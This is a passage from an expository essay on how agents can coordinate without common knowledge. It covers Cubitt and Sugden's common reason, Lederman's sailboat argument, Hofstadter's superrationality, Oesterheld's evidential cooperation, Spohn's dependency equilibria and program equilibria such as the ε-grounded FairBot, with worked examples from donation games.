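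Repeating the last inference produces the whole chain, in which everyone has reason to believe each theorem, reason to believe that everyone has reason to believe it, and so on. Cubitt and Sugden compare common reason to a subroutine that each player can run alone, so it doesn't require a group mind. In the example above, "the teacher spoke" would be an axiom of common reason.

To apply this to a game, they give common reason a decision rule for each player. A decision rule is a set of maxims of the form

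$$\text{prediction about the other players} \Rightarrow \text{recommendation to this player}.$$

A prediction lists some of the others' acts as possible or impossible, and a recommendation lists some of the player's own acts as permissible or impermissible. Common reason also has a rule for turning recommendations into predictions. If Joe has reason to believe that an act is impermissible for him, one may infer that he will not choose it, and if he has reason to believe that it is permissible, that he might.

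The players may be able to prove an act permissible or impermissible. If they can prove neither, the act is undecided.

### Running the procedure on a small game

Cubitt and Sugden's first example is the game below, here with Ida and Joe as the players.

| | Joe: left | Joe: right |
|---|---|---|
| **Ida: first** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| **Ida: second** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |
| **Ida: third** | −1, 3 | 1, 5 |

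Both players follow a cautious version of expected utility. A cautious player assigns zero probability to acts that would be irrational for the other player and positive probability to every rational one. An act is permissible if it maximizes expected utility for all the probabilities that fit the prediction, and impermissible if it does so for none of them.

The *recommendation algorithm* starts without any predictions. In each round it applies the players' decision rules and turns the resulting recommendations into predictions for the next round, until nothing changes.

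1. If Joe is sure to choose left, Ida does better with first than with third. If there is any chance of right, she does better with second than with third. Third is therefore impermissible. Nothing follows yet about Joe, because right is his best act if third is likely enough.
2. Joe can now rule out third. Against second, left pays him 3 and right pays 2, and against first both pay 0. Left is therefore permissible whatever probabilities he gives to first and second. Right is best only if he gives second no probability at all, and common reason does not settle whether he should.
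3. Ida can infer that Joe might choose left. If p is the probability that he does, second is worth 2 − 3p to her and first is worth 0. First is best if p is at least 2/3, and second is best if p is at most 2/3. Nothing further follows for either player, so the algorithm stops.

Left is permissible, third is impermissible, and the other three acts are undecided. Cubitt and Sugden prove that the algorithm always stops and finds exactly those acts whose status the players can establish by common reason. Each round corresponds to steps that Ida and Joe could take themselves.

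### Aumann's model and the problem of caution

The standard model of common knowledge of rationality, which Aumann published in 1987, instead uses a set of possible states, as Cubitt and Sugden set it out. Each state specifies what every player does and knows, and each player has prior probabilities that she updates on what she knows. In every state, every player maximizes expected utility given her information. Because no player is irrational in any state, it is common knowledge that everyone is rational.

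In such a model, a player either chooses an act in some state or never chooses it, so no act is undecided. The model describes what the players know about each other's acts, but not how they could have worked it out. This causes problems when the players are cautious.

Suppose there is a cautious Aumann-style model of Ida and Joe's game in which Ida sometimes chooses second. Joe must then give second some probability, and since he knows she won't choose third, he strictly prefers left. But if Joe always chooses left, Ida gets 0 from first and −1 from second, so she never chooses second, which contradicts the assumption. Ida therefore always chooses first in every such model.

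If Ida always chooses first, Joe gets 0 whatever he does, so both of his acts are rational and she must give each some probability. First is best for her only if she gives left a probability of at least 2/3. But Joe's way of breaking ties is private, and she has no reason to expect him to favour left so strongly. Cubitt and Sugden call this the Proving Too Much Paradox, because common knowledge of a standard of rationality seems to let Ida infer how Joe breaks ties. In their own model she cannot infer this, and first, second and right stay undecided.

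In another of their examples, no cautious version of Aumann's model exists. Tom, Dick and Harry are staying at an isolated hotel, and each can eat in the restaurant or in his room. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom. Each gets 0 if he goes to the restaurant and the man he is avoiding is there, and 1 otherwise. If Tom might go to the restaurant, a cautious Harry stays in his room. Dick then has no risk of meeting Harry and might go, so a cautious Tom stays in his room. But if Tom is sure to stay in his room, Harry might go to the restaurant, so Dick stays in his room and Tom might go after all. Each assumption about Tom therefore leads to its opposite. In the common-reasoning model, eating in his room is permissible for each man, and going to the restaurant is undecided.

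Their general result is that common reason never leads to a contradiction, for any finite game and any list of coherent decision rules. A rule is coherent if its recommendations for any given prediction don't contradict each other, and if a more complete prediction can add recommendations but not cancel any. Caution, expected utility and even some silly rules meet this condition.

A defender of Aumann could reply that these paradoxes show that rationality does not require caution. Cubitt and Sugden answer that whether a standard is correct is a separate question from whether people could have common knowledge of it. They also acknowledge that others have adapted Aumann's framework to avoid some of the paradoxes, for example by replacing certainty with near-certainty. Their own model avoids contradiction by supporting fewer conclusions, which is a real drawback for a player who has to choose.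 Ida can conclude that she should not choose third, but not whether to choose first or second.

### Must everyone follow the same decision theory?

The consistency result covers any list that assigns one decision rule to each player, even if the rules differ. So Alice and Bob need to agree on which decision theory each of them follows, but they can disagree about which one is correct.

In the earlier game, Ida had a safe act, M, and two risky ones, T and B. Suppose that, by common reason, Ida maximizes expected utility and Joe uses maximin, and neither tosses coins. As before, Ida rules out M. R is better for Joe than L whether Ida chooses T or B, so he chooses R under maximin too, and Ida chooses T. This settles what both players do, even though each may think the other's decision theory is mistaken.

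If Ida is known to use maximin instead, the algorithm stops in the first round with all five acts undecided. M is best for her if Joe might choose either act, but not if she can rule one of them out, and at the start the players have established neither that both his acts are possible nor that one is ruled out. Joe's best act depends on hers, so the algorithm can't settle his choice first either.

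Suppose next that it is common reason only that Ida uses one of these two rules. The maxims shared by two coherent rules also form a coherent rule, so the model still works if common reason contains only the shared maxims. In this game, those maxims don't settle any act. As with Epstein's elimination procedure, agreement on the range of possible rules is enough to start reasoning but may lead to weaker conclusions.

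Cubitt and Sugden's models leave out the doubt that started the regress. Their basic statements cover which acts are possible and which are permissible. They don't cover which decision rule a player follows, and they don't involve probabilities, so they cannot express Alice's 0.6 probability that Bob follows evidential decision theory. The models also give all players the same private reasoning, although Cubitt and Sugden note that a more complex version could relax this. If Ida maximizes expected utility but Joe thinks she uses maximin, the two do not have the common reason that the models assume.

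Lewis's basic argument is more flexible, because φ can be anything, including a statement about probabilities. If the teacher reads out a trusted survey, Alice and Bob can have reasons of every order to believe its result. They still have to get from that result to an act, and evidential theory makes this step a problem. A maxim starts from a single prediction about Bob, which stays the same whichever act Alice is considering. That suits a causal reasoner in the donation game, whose rule is to defect whatever the prediction. An evidential Alice needs two predictions, one for each of her acts. Giving her the maxim "cooperate, whatever the prediction" would keep the model consistent, but the modeller would be assuming cooperation instead of explaining it.

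### Reasons that conflict

In Cubitt and Sugden's framework, a person has reason to believe whatever follows from the axioms and rules she accepts. Vromen objects that reasons can conflict. In a well-known example, Richard Nixon was a Quaker, which is a reason to believe he was a pacifist, and a Republican, which is a reason to believe he was not. If reasons to believe are theorems of a consistent system, nobody can have both of these reasons. This reading of Lewis also implies that everyone has reason to believe every logical truth, and Vromen doubts that Lewis would have wanted that.

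Alice may well be in the Nixon situation. Bob's education could suggest that he is a causal reasoner, while his past choices could suggest that he is an evidential one, and both facts could be public. She and Bob would then have two chains of reasons that lead to opposite conclusions at every order of belief. Vromen's reconstruction treats reasons as things one can reason about, which leaves room for conflicts like this. But to choose, Alice also has to know how strong each reason is.

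### Lederman's sailboat

*Uncommon Knowledge* (Lederman 2017) objects to common knowledge on the grounds that people cannot know each other's minds precisely enough, and this objection applies even to ideal reasoners. Lederman thinks the familiar complaint that no finite mind can hold infinitely many beliefs is weak. He knows that there is not exactly one unicorn, not exactly two, and so on for every number, without any strain on his memory.

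In his example, two ideal reasoners, Roman and Columba, are on a game show. They can see each other's faces and a sailboat with a mast 300 cm tall. If both press a button, each wins $1,000 if the mast is taller than 100 cm and loses $100 otherwise. A player who presses alone also loses $100. The fact that the mast is taller than 100 cm seems as public as any fact could be.

People vary a little, however, in how tall things look to them. Lederman assumes that if the mast looks a certain height to one player, then for all that player knows, it looks 3% shorter to the other. If it looks 300 cm tall to Roman, then for all he knows it looks 291 cm tall to Columba. If it did, then for all she knew it would look about 282 cm tall to him. After 37 such steps the height is

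$$300 \times 0.97^{37} \approx 97 \text{ cm},$$

which is below 100. At that order, the players' knowledge no longer rules out that the mast looks too short to one of them, and one order later it no longer rules out that the mast *is* too short. So they don't have common knowledge that it is taller than 100 cm.

Lederman extends the argument to sounds. Enough small changes in volume and pitch turn a sentence into an animal noise, so the teacher's announcement would not give Alice and Bob common knowledge that she had said anything. He directs the argument at Lewis, among others, because Lewis's account is supposed to yield common knowledge among ideal reasoners.

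Bozdag and Roy (2025), in *Common Knowledge, Sailboats, and Publicity*, accept that Roman and Columba lack common knowledge but argue that they can still have Lewis's chain of reasons. Roman can't rule out that the mast is 291 cm tall, but that doesn't give him a reason to believe that it is. He has only a conditional reason: if it were 291 cm, Columba would have reason to believe that it was about that height. Lederman's argument links a series of such possibilities, but it would have to link reasons to undermine Lewis's chain. At each step, Roman's best evidence still supports 300 cm, so he can have reasons of every order to believe that the mast is taller than 100 cm.

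I find this convincing as a defence of Lewis's chain, but it shows only that the chain is compatible with Lederman's premises. Bozdag and Roy assume that the players' shared view of the stage meets Lewis's conditions. The chain they defend is also weaker than common knowledge, because a reason to believe something need not rule out the opposite. That may be enough for Alice, who doesn't need to be certain in the donation game that Bob will match her choice. But she does need a gap of more than 1/3 between two probabilities, and "reason to believe" doesn't specify how probable anything is.

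Lederman also argues that people can coordinate without common knowledge. Roman should press if Columba will, and he can expect her to because, in his experience, people usually do their part when one outcome is obviously best for everyone. Given the show's payoffs, he gains on average from pressing if the probability that she presses is above 1/11. Even with common knowledge of the payoffs, the height of the mast and each other's rationality, Lederman notes, both players could fail to press. He adds that Lewis himself did not think higher-order expectations were necessary to explain what people do.

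In the donation game, experience is less useful to Alice if she follows evidential decision theory. She can learn from it how often people like Bob cooperate. But to learn how much more likely Bob is to cooperate if she does, she also needs to know how those people's partners reasoned and chose.

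## Can similarity between agents replace beliefs about beliefs?

If Alice has good reason to think that Bob reasons as she does, she may not need to work out what he believes about her, because he will probably reach whatever conclusion she does. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter offered this idea as a way to avoid the regress altogether. He coined the term "superrationality" for it in a June 1983 column for *Scientific American*, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985). The philosopher Lawrence Davis had made a similar argument in 1977.

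### The argument from shared reasoning

Hofstadter sent the same letter to twenty friends. Each had to answer C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone, and the answer served as their move in nineteen prisoner's dilemmas, one against each of the others. Two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. A defector paired with a cooperator got $5, and the cooperator got nothing. Each friend would get $57 if all twenty cooperated and $19 if all twenty defected.

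He hoped that the players would reason as follows:

1. All of us face the same situation and will choose by reasoning alone.
2. If reasoning settles the answer, it gives everyone the same answer, just as two schoolchildren who correctly divide 507 by 13 both get 39.
3. So either all of us will cooperate or all of us will defect.
4. I prefer $57 to $19.
5. So reason tells me, and everyone else, to cooperate.

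The argument doesn't require any player's choice to influence another's. Hofstadter imagines the other players' answers already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 changes her opinion about what the other children's envelopes contain, without thinking that the numbers inside have changed. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating should do the same. A forum post, *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, identifies this comparison with the core insight of Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory.

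The first premise is stronger than it looks, because Hofstadter adds that the players must rely on each other to be rational, rely on each other to rely on this, and so on. He therefore defines superrational thinkers recursively, as those who take into account that they are in a group of superrational thinkers. He believes they can do this in one finite step. Once they see that their situation is symmetric, they only have to ask which act would be better if everyone chose it. But a player can safely take that step only if she is confident that the others will too, and Alice has no such confidence in Bob.

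### How the twenty friends chose

Fourteen players defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Hofstadter had expected most of them to cooperate. The mathematics writer Martin Gardner complained of "endless regresses" and then defected. Sidney Nagel lay awake looking for a justification for cooperating but found none, because his choice couldn't affect anyone else's. The cooperators quoted in the column had reasons unrelated to the argument. The philosopher Daniel Dennett said he would rather be the person who bought the Brooklyn Bridge than the one who sold it, Charles Brenner didn't want a journal to record him as a defector, and Chris Morgan tossed a coin.

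Scott Buresh came closest to the intended reasoning. He assumed that the others were having the same thoughts he was, noticed that he wanted to cooperate about a third of the time, and concluded that six or seven people would cooperate. Then he treated that number as fixed and defected. He used his own wavering as evidence about the other players, but didn't use his final choice that way.

Hofstadter's twenty friends are a small and unusual sample, and his letter didn't say that everyone would decide by reasoning alone, though he later wished it had. Even so, intelligent players with identical letters did not converge on one answer, which is a problem for anyone who wants to apply the second premise to real people.

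### One's own choice as evidence

In *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, Oesterheld (2017) turns the experiment into a twenty-player donation game. Each cooperator gives $2 to each of the other nineteen players, and each defector gives herself $5. Each player gets $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect. A lone defector gets $43.

Oesterheld considers two versions of the letter. The first tells the players that they are all rational and decide correctly in strange situations like this one, so a player can infer that if she reasons correctly, she and the others will all reach the rational decision. The second tells them that they think about such situations in similar ways, so a player only has to suppose that whatever leads her to a choice will tend to lead the others to the same one. Oesterheld prefers to argue from similarity because he finds it more rigorous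 and because there is usually no authority to certify that everyone is rational.

Suppose Alice is one of the twenty, and let N be the number of other players who cooperate. She expects $2 × E[N | I cooperate] from cooperating and $5 + $2 × E[N | I defect] from defecting, where E stands for the expected value. An evidential Alice therefore cooperates if

$$E[N \mid \text{I cooperate}] - E[N \mid \text{I defect}] > 2.5.$$

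Her cooperation has to raise the average probability that another player cooperates by about 13 percentage points, compared with 33 in the two-player game with b = 3 and c = 1. She doesn't need to know which players resemble her. If three of them are exact copies and the other sixteen choose independently of her, her cooperation is associated with an extra $6 from the copies, which is more than the $5 she gives up.

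To apply this condition, Alice seems to need only one number, which measures how strongly her choice is connected with the other players' choices. The condition doesn't refer to what they believe about her. They may well reason through long chains of "she thinks that I think", but so may she, and if the chains are alike, they will reach the same conclusion.

How many others a player expects to cooperate also depends on what else she knows. In Oesterheld's example of the devious postal worker, a player is about to mail in her choice to cooperate when a postal worker with a nearly perfect record tells her that eighteen of the other nineteen players will defect. She now expects about one other cooperator whatever she does, so she defects. If all the players hear such forecasts, nearly all of them defect. She would also defect if told that everyone else will cooperate, because her choice would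 again not be evidence about theirs. Oesterheld's remedy is for her to follow the policy she would have committed to before hearing any forecast, which is to cooperate whatever the forecast is.

Knowing Bob's beliefs in detail could affect Alice in the same way as the forecast. If she could work out his act from his decision theory and beliefs before choosing her own, her choice would give her no further evidence about his. Her similarity to Bob can support cooperation only while she is unsure what he will do.

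### Similar in what respect?

Two players can differ in many ways without weakening the connection between their choices. Oesterheld's examples include a forgotten childhood memory, skill at basketball and the font of the letter. Only differences that affect the players' reasoning matter. His general rule is that someone who acts only for a certain reason learns nothing about people who don't know or care about that reason. If Alice cooperates only because she accepts superrationality, her choice is no evidence about nineteen players who make fun of it. So to estimate how strong the connection is, she needs an opinion about who accepts this kind of argument, which is a first-order belief about the others' decision theories.

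She also has to decide which of Bob's acts count as "the same" as hers. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who adopts the policy "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". He would do very well if everyone followed it. But he makes the exception because he wants more money, and a player called Dana with the same reason will make an exception for Dana.

In some games, nobody benefits if everyone acts identically. Hofstadter's "Platonia dilemma" offers a billion dollars to one of twenty people if that person alone sends a telegram. If all twenty send one or none do, nobody wins. Superrational players would all follow the same policy of sending a telegram with probability 1/20, which can lead them to act differently. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is then about 38%.

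Games without symmetry are harder. Oesterheld describes three players who own different amounts of vanilla and strawberry cake, have different tastes, and can send each other pieces but cannot talk. All three could gain from an exchange, but it is unclear how much vanilla Alice should expect in return if she sends someone a strawberry cake. He proposes that everyone maximize the same weighted sum of all the players' utilities, so that they share a goal even though their acts differ.

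They would still have to choose the same weights. Agreeing on equal weights would not be enough, because a utility function has no natural scale. We can describe a player who likes strawberry four times as much as vanilla by the numbers 4 and 1 or by 400 and 100, and the second description gives her a hundred times as much influence on the sum. To be similar enough for this game, players who follow evidential decision theory must also measure utility in the same way, and each needs some reason to think that the others do. Oesterheld doubts that there is any simple general method for working out how the decisions of different agents are connected.

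### Does one number hide a hierarchy?

Agents can follow the same rule and still choose differently because their beliefs differ. In the two-player donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose that Alice cooperates if she thinks the connection between her choice and Bob's is stronger than 1/3. She is 80% sure that Bob follows this rule too, and she expects him to defect if he doesn't. If she could assume that Bob's estimate always falls on the same side of 1/3 as hers, the connection would be 0.8 and she would cooperate.

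But suppose Alice thinks that if Bob follows the rule, there is only a 40% chance he sees the situation as she does. If he doesn't see it that way, she expects his estimate of their likeness to be so low that he defects whatever she does. The connection is then 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, so she defects. Her 40% is a belief about Bob's estimate, which depends in turn on what he thinks hers is. Alice still needs only one number to choose, but that number depends on a hierarchy of beliefs.

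Exact copies in the same circumstances avoid this difficulty because they share beliefs as well as a decision rule. Alice doesn't have to find out what her copy thinks of her, because she thinks the same of her copy. They will choose alike unless chance affects their decisions. She has no such guarantee with someone who uses the same decision theory but whose beliefs may differ from hers.

Perhaps she could skip the hierarchy by looking at how pairs of similar people have chosen in the past. She would need to compare how often people cooperated when their partners cooperated and when their partners defected. The share of pairs that match can mislead her, because if 90% of people defect and everyone chooses independently, 82% of pairs will match even though neither member's choice is evidence about the other's. But the comparison she needs may be impossible to make. Oesterheld notes that if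 two similar agents made the same decision over and over, the record would show no correlation. If both had always cooperated, for example, it would contain no case in which either defected.

Similarity can also make doubts worse. Hofstadter describes a game suggested by his friend Bob Wolf, in which each of twenty people can push a button. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000. If anyone pushes, those who pushed get $100 and the rest get nothing. Not pushing seems the obvious choice, but a player who wavers slightly and thinks the others are like her will conclude that they are wavering too, which gives her more reason to waver. Hofstadter calls this "reverberant doubt" and suspects that quick, clever reasoners are especially prone to it.

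If each of the other nineteen players pushes with an independent probability of 1%, a player who holds back still expects about $826. Pushing is better only if that probability is above about 11%. A slight doubt is therefore not a reason to push unless it grows, and whether it grows depends on how strongly the players react to the hesitation they expect from each other. To rule out an avalanche of doubt, a player needs some idea of what the others expect of each other.

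In the twenty-player donation game, everyone gets the same letter. If the players know this, the letter can give them reasons of every order to believe that they think alike, as the teacher's announcement did for Alice and Bob. Telling each player the same news in private would not give them all of these reasons.

### The symmetry objection

The economists Dekel and Gul, in *Rationality and knowledge in game theory*, object that the argument from symmetry confuses a conclusion about how people will play with an assumption about how they behave. They agree that two rational players in a prisoner's dilemma will do the same thing. But this is a prediction about players who act as the theory prescribes, and it comes true if both defect. To check whether defecting is rational, a player has to ask what would happen if she cooperated instead. That would depart from the prediction, so she can no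 longer rely on any part of it about her own behaviour, including the claim that her act will match the other player's.

Dekel and Gul treat Newcomb's problem in the same way. They would take both boxes, so a predictor who knew them well would leave the uncertain box empty. If one of them took only that box, the predictor would have been wrong.

An evidential reasoner can reply that Alice isn't departing from anything. She has not yet predicted her own act, and her belief that Bob will match it rests on evidence about how they both think. The reply is most convincing for exact copies whose decisions involve no chance. As Oesterheld points out, two such copies cannot choose differently in the same situation. Alice would therefore know it was impossible for her copy to defect while she cooperated. Dekel and Gul's test holds the other player's act fixed while Alice's varies. That is the right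 test if only the effects of her act matter, which evidential theorists deny. So the objection cannot settle the dispute between the two theories.

It does succeed against one version of Hofstadter's argument. Suppose the letter says only that the players are rational, and suppose that defecting is in fact the rational choice. A player who cooperates is then making a mistake, and she has no reason to expect the others, who are rational, to make it too. The argument compares a world in which cooperating is rational for everyone with one in which defecting is, but only one of these is possible, and a player's preference for $57 over $19 has no effect on which one it is. The letter about similarity avoids this problem because players who think alike tend to make the same mistakes.

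### Dependency equilibrium

In *Dependency Equilibria*, Wolfgang Spohn (2007) agrees that cooperation can be rational in a single prisoner's dilemma, but thinks the argument from matching is too quick. Players also match if both defect, and it is hard to say what matching means in an asymmetric game. He wants a general theory of rational play with cooperation as one of its results. Spohn (2003) had introduced the central idea, a new kind of equilibrium.

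In a Nash equilibrium, the standard notion in game theory, each player's choice is best given what the other is expected to do, and the two choices are independent. A dependency equilibrium is a single probability distribution P over pairs of acts, and it allows the acts to be correlated. Every act that has a positive probability must be at least as good as any alternative, where each act is judged by the probabilities conditional on that act. For Alice, with acts a and a′, Bob's acts b and her utility u, this means

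$$\sum_b P(b \mid a)\,u(a,b) \;\geq\; \sum_b P(b \mid a')\,u(a',b) \quad \text{whenever } P(a) > 0.$$

The same must hold for Bob. If an act has probability zero, the probabilities conditional on it are undefined, so Spohn obtains them as limits of the conditional probabilities in distributions that give every pair of acts positive probability.

We can find such equilibria for the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1. Suppose that each player cooperates with probability x, which is neither 0 nor 1. As before, let p and q be the probabilities that Bob cooperates given that Alice cooperates and given that she defects. Both of her acts have positive probability, so they must be equally good, which requires 3p − 1 = 3q. Bob's overall probability of cooperating must also come out as x, so xp + (1 − x)q = x. The solution is

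$$p = \frac{1+2x}{3}, \qquad q = \frac{2x}{3},$$

and each player expects 2x. If x is 1/2, the equilibrium is:

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| **Alice defects** | 1/6 | 1/3 |

Alice thinks that Bob will cooperate with probability 2/3 if she does and 1/3 if she doesn't, so her expected payoff is 1 either way. As x approaches 0, the equilibrium approaches mutual defection, and as x approaches 1, it approaches mutual cooperation, where each player's expected payoff is 2. Spohn's own example is equivalent to a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1 in which each player gets an extra payoff of 1. Its symmetric equilibria have the same form, with a gap of 1/2 between p and q.

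Mutual defection and mutual cooperation are both dependency equilibria, so the theory permits cooperation but doesn't require it. The two equilibria differ in what Alice believes Bob would do if she chose the other act. For mutual cooperation, she must think he would cooperate with a probability of at most 2/3 if she defected, and for mutual defection, with a probability of at most 1/3 if she cooperated.

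In a later manuscript also titled *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus note that rational players would have to cooperate if they also had to choose an equilibrium that cannot be improved for one player without harming the other. Without such a rule, the theory also permits strange results. In one of their examples, two players get 2 each if both pick the first option, 1 each if both pick the second, and nothing if they differ. If each is sure that the other's choice will be the opposite of her own, they are in equilibrium and get nothing.

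Spohn argues that the correlation between acts in a dependency equilibrium can come from a common cause that shaped both players before they chose, so it doesn't require a causal loop in which each act influences the other. In the original story of the prisoner's dilemma, for example, the two prisoners may have committed crimes together for years and learned to think alike, and they may still think alike after the police separate them. Oesterheld instead sees the connection as logical. If two agents use the same decision procedure, it gives the same output for both, whatever their histories. His account is therefore easier to apply to agents who have never been in contact.

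In the manuscript, Spohn and colleagues also state that players will be in a dependency equilibrium if both know the game, each other's rationality and each other's correlated beliefs, and if both know that they both know this. These two orders of knowledge are much less than common knowledge, which would require an endless regress. But "rationality" here means maximizing conditional expected utility, so each player must already know that the other reasons evidentially and which probabilities the other uses. These are the things Alice was unsure about at the start. Spohn and colleagues also describe ways players could reach an equilibrium by revising their beliefs step by step, though this process need not converge.

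*Entangled Equilibria and the Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, a self-described sketchy forum post, generalizes Nash equilibrium to agents who don't follow causal decision theory. In its model, two players cooperate because they believe they are similar, without predicting each other. Portakal and Windisch (2024) study the geometry of dependency equilibria, which are solutions to a system of polynomial equations, and include the cases with zero probabilities that earlier geometric work left out. Such work can describe the usually large set of equilibria, but Alice would still have to find out which one she and Bob are in.

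### Agents who can never meet

Oesterheld doubts that superrationality matters much between people on Earth, who usually have better evidence about each other than their own choices provide. He applies it to agents in distant parts of a very large universe, or in other universes, if those exist. These agents can't communicate with us or affect us, and no one can tell us what they will do. Alice can still "cooperate" with them by promoting what they value in her own part of the universe. If she cares only about reducing suffering and has little left to reduce, she might help create a society rich in art and science. An agent elsewhere who cares about art might be in the reverse position and reduce suffering.

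Correlations with such agents can be very weak and still matter, because there may be so many of them. If Alice's cooperation makes each of a billion agents one percentage point more likely to cooperate, she should expect ten million more cooperators. Some agents might tend to do the opposite of Alice, but Oesterheld argues that negative correlations are more limited than positive ones. If Bob always does the opposite of Alice, and a third agent always does the opposite of Bob, then the third agent always does the same as Alice.

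Oesterheld works out a simplified case in which n superrational agents all choose alike. Each can produce an amount of utility $b_u$ for herself or an amount $b_o$ for each of k superrational agents picked at random. If all n help others, each of them expects to benefit k times, so Alice should help if

$$k\,b_o > b_u.$$

In his example of the suffering reducer, helping other values produces 100 units and helping her own produces 1, so she should help the other values even if k is 1.

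Oesterheld argues that Alice should help even superrational agents who can do nothing for her, because her choice may be correlated with the choices of others who can. But he holds that she gains in this way only by helping superrational cooperators. If she adopts a policy of helping everyone, agents who reason like her will probably adopt it too, and part of their help will go to agents who never cooperate on superrational grounds. To direct her help well, Alice needs a view about which distant agents accept superrational reasoning and what those agents value.

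Suppose she cannot tell the agents apart, and only a share f of those she helps are superrational. If the agents who think like her spread their help in the same way, she can expect $f\,k\,b_o$ in return. When k is 1 and $b_o$ is 100 times $b_u$, helping is worthwhile only if f is above 1%. Oesterheld supposes that 99.99% of agents have no correlation with her at all, and says that it doesn't matter if she inadvertently benefits many free riders. This is true of the number of extra cooperators she can expect, but it leaves out how much of their help will reach her. If f were 0.01%, $k\,b_o$ would have to be more than 10,000 times $b_u$. This is possible, since a single act could benefit everyone who holds a certain value.

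The share f also brings back beliefs about beliefs. A distant agent who accepts superrationality but thinks that too few others do will not help anyone. Alice therefore has to estimate how many agents accept the argument *and* are optimistic enough about others to act on it. The large population makes this easier in one respect, because she needs only an average and not the beliefs of a particular agent like Bob. But she has no data on what distant civilizations believe from which to estimate that average.

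Research on this proposal is now called "evidential cooperation in large worlds". The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research organization, keeps a list of this work, *Overview*, with entries up to 2025. They include Johannes Treutlein's model of the gains from cooperation when agents are uncertain about each other, and a piece on when an evidential reasoner would look for evidence about correlations. CLR says the subject is not currently one of its research priorities.

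## Can agents that compute each other's reasoning avoid an endless loop?

If similarity doesn't settle what Bob will do, Alice could try to predict him by working through his reasoning herself. The economist Ken Binmore studied players of this kind in 1987. In his model, as Cubitt and Sugden describe it, every player is a Turing machine (an idealized computer that follows a fixed list of instructions) that tries to choose rationally by simulating the others' reasoning. If Alice and Bob are both such machines, her simulation of him has to contain his simulation of her, which contains another simulation of him, and so on, so neither machine ever chooses. Binmore took this regress to show that "perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal".

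Better programming can't remove the problem completely, because no program can predict every other program. Suppose Alice's program always halted with a correct prediction of its opponent's act. Bob could then write a program that runs hers to get the prediction about itself and does the opposite, which would make the prediction wrong. So if Alice's program never predicts wrongly, it must fail to produce a prediction for some opponents.

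Binmore nevertheless wanted rational players to cope with opponents unlike themselves and to exploit bad play. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) quotes his comparison of a player who can't do this to an "unlucky" bridge expert, who usually loses but explains that he would have won if his opponents had played correctly. Later researchers have mostly asked for less. They look for programs that handle a useful range of opponents, and a program can often do that without fully predicting what an opponent will do.

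### Programs that read each other's code

Binmore suggested that play could begin with an exchange of Gödel numbers, which encode each machine's complete program. Moshe Tennenholtz developed a general theory of such games in 2004 and called its central concept *program equilibrium*. Alice and Bob each submit a program, which reads the other program's code and then chooses an act for its player. Two programs are in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

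*Foundations of Cooperative AI* (Conitzer and Oesterheld, 2023) gives the example of two charitable funds, each allocating its last $10,000. Both value a dollar spent against global warming at 2 units, but each values a dollar spent on cleaning its own town's streets at 3. The choice of how to spend each dollar is therefore a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. If AI systems with public code managed the funds, each could read the other's code before spending anything.

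The simplest cooperative program cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. It only compares the code and doesn't simulate the opponent, so no loop can start. If Alice and Bob both submit this program in the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, they get 2 each. If Bob submits anything else, Alice's program defects and he gets at most 0.

This works even if both players are causal reasoners. Alice's program reads Bob's, so his choice of program affects what hers does, whereas his act in the original game had no effect on Alice's. This can give him a causal reason to submit a program that cooperates, and it matters much less whether Alice thinks he is a causal or an evidential reasoner.

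Tennenholtz used text comparison to prove a *folk theorem*, a result about which payoffs equilibria can support. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024) states that programs can sustain any payoffs the players could get by choosing independently, provided that each player gets at least as much as the others could hold them to. In the donation game that minimum is 0, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both equilibrium outcomes. In the interview *49 - Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), Oesterheld describes an equilibrium in which one player always cooperates and the other cooperates only 60% of the time. With our payoffs, their expected payoffs would be 0.8 and 2.4, respectively.

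Text comparison requires the players to agree on the exact text beforehand. Two such programs will defect against each other if one has an extra space, or if one says "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" and the other says "if they are the same, cooperate, otherwise defect". Looser tests, such as checking the opponent's code for particular words, can be fooled. Oesterheld recalls an early tournament in which many programs did this, and thinks that the winner contained such words but defected anyway.

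### Simulation with a way out

Alice would do better with a program that responds to what Bob's program does, however he wrote it. The obvious candidate runs the opponent's program and copies its action, but two such programs would run each other forever, like Binmore's machines. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) fixes this with a program he calls the ε-grounded FairBot. It cooperates with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs the opponent's program with FairBot as its opponent and copies the result.

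When two of these programs meet, Alice's runs Bob's with probability 1 − ε. The simulated copy of Bob's program then runs hers with probability 1 − ε, and so on. The probability of at least k nested simulations is (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the expected number is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{\infty}(1-\varepsilon)^k = \frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}.$$

This is 9 if ε is 0.1 and 99 if ε is 0.01. The chain has no maximum length, but it ends with probability 1. With ε = 0.01, it reaches a thousand simulations in only about one run in 23,000. The last copy in the chain cooperates without running a simulation. The copy that simulated it cooperates in response, and so on up to the real programs, so both always cooperate. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Here the earlier rounds are only simulated.

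To see whether Bob could gain by submitting something else, suppose his program cooperates with probability y against Alice's. Hers cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)y, so he expects

$$3[\varepsilon + (1-\varepsilon)y] - y = 3\varepsilon + (2 - 3\varepsilon)y.$$

If ε is below 2/3, this is highest when y is 1, so Bob can do no better than always cooperate. For other benefits and costs, the condition is 1 − ε > c/b. In the original donation game, an evidential Alice also needed a gap of more than c/b between two conditional probabilities, but she had to estimate it. In the program game, she and Bob can read the size of the gap from the code, and a causal reasoner accepts it too.

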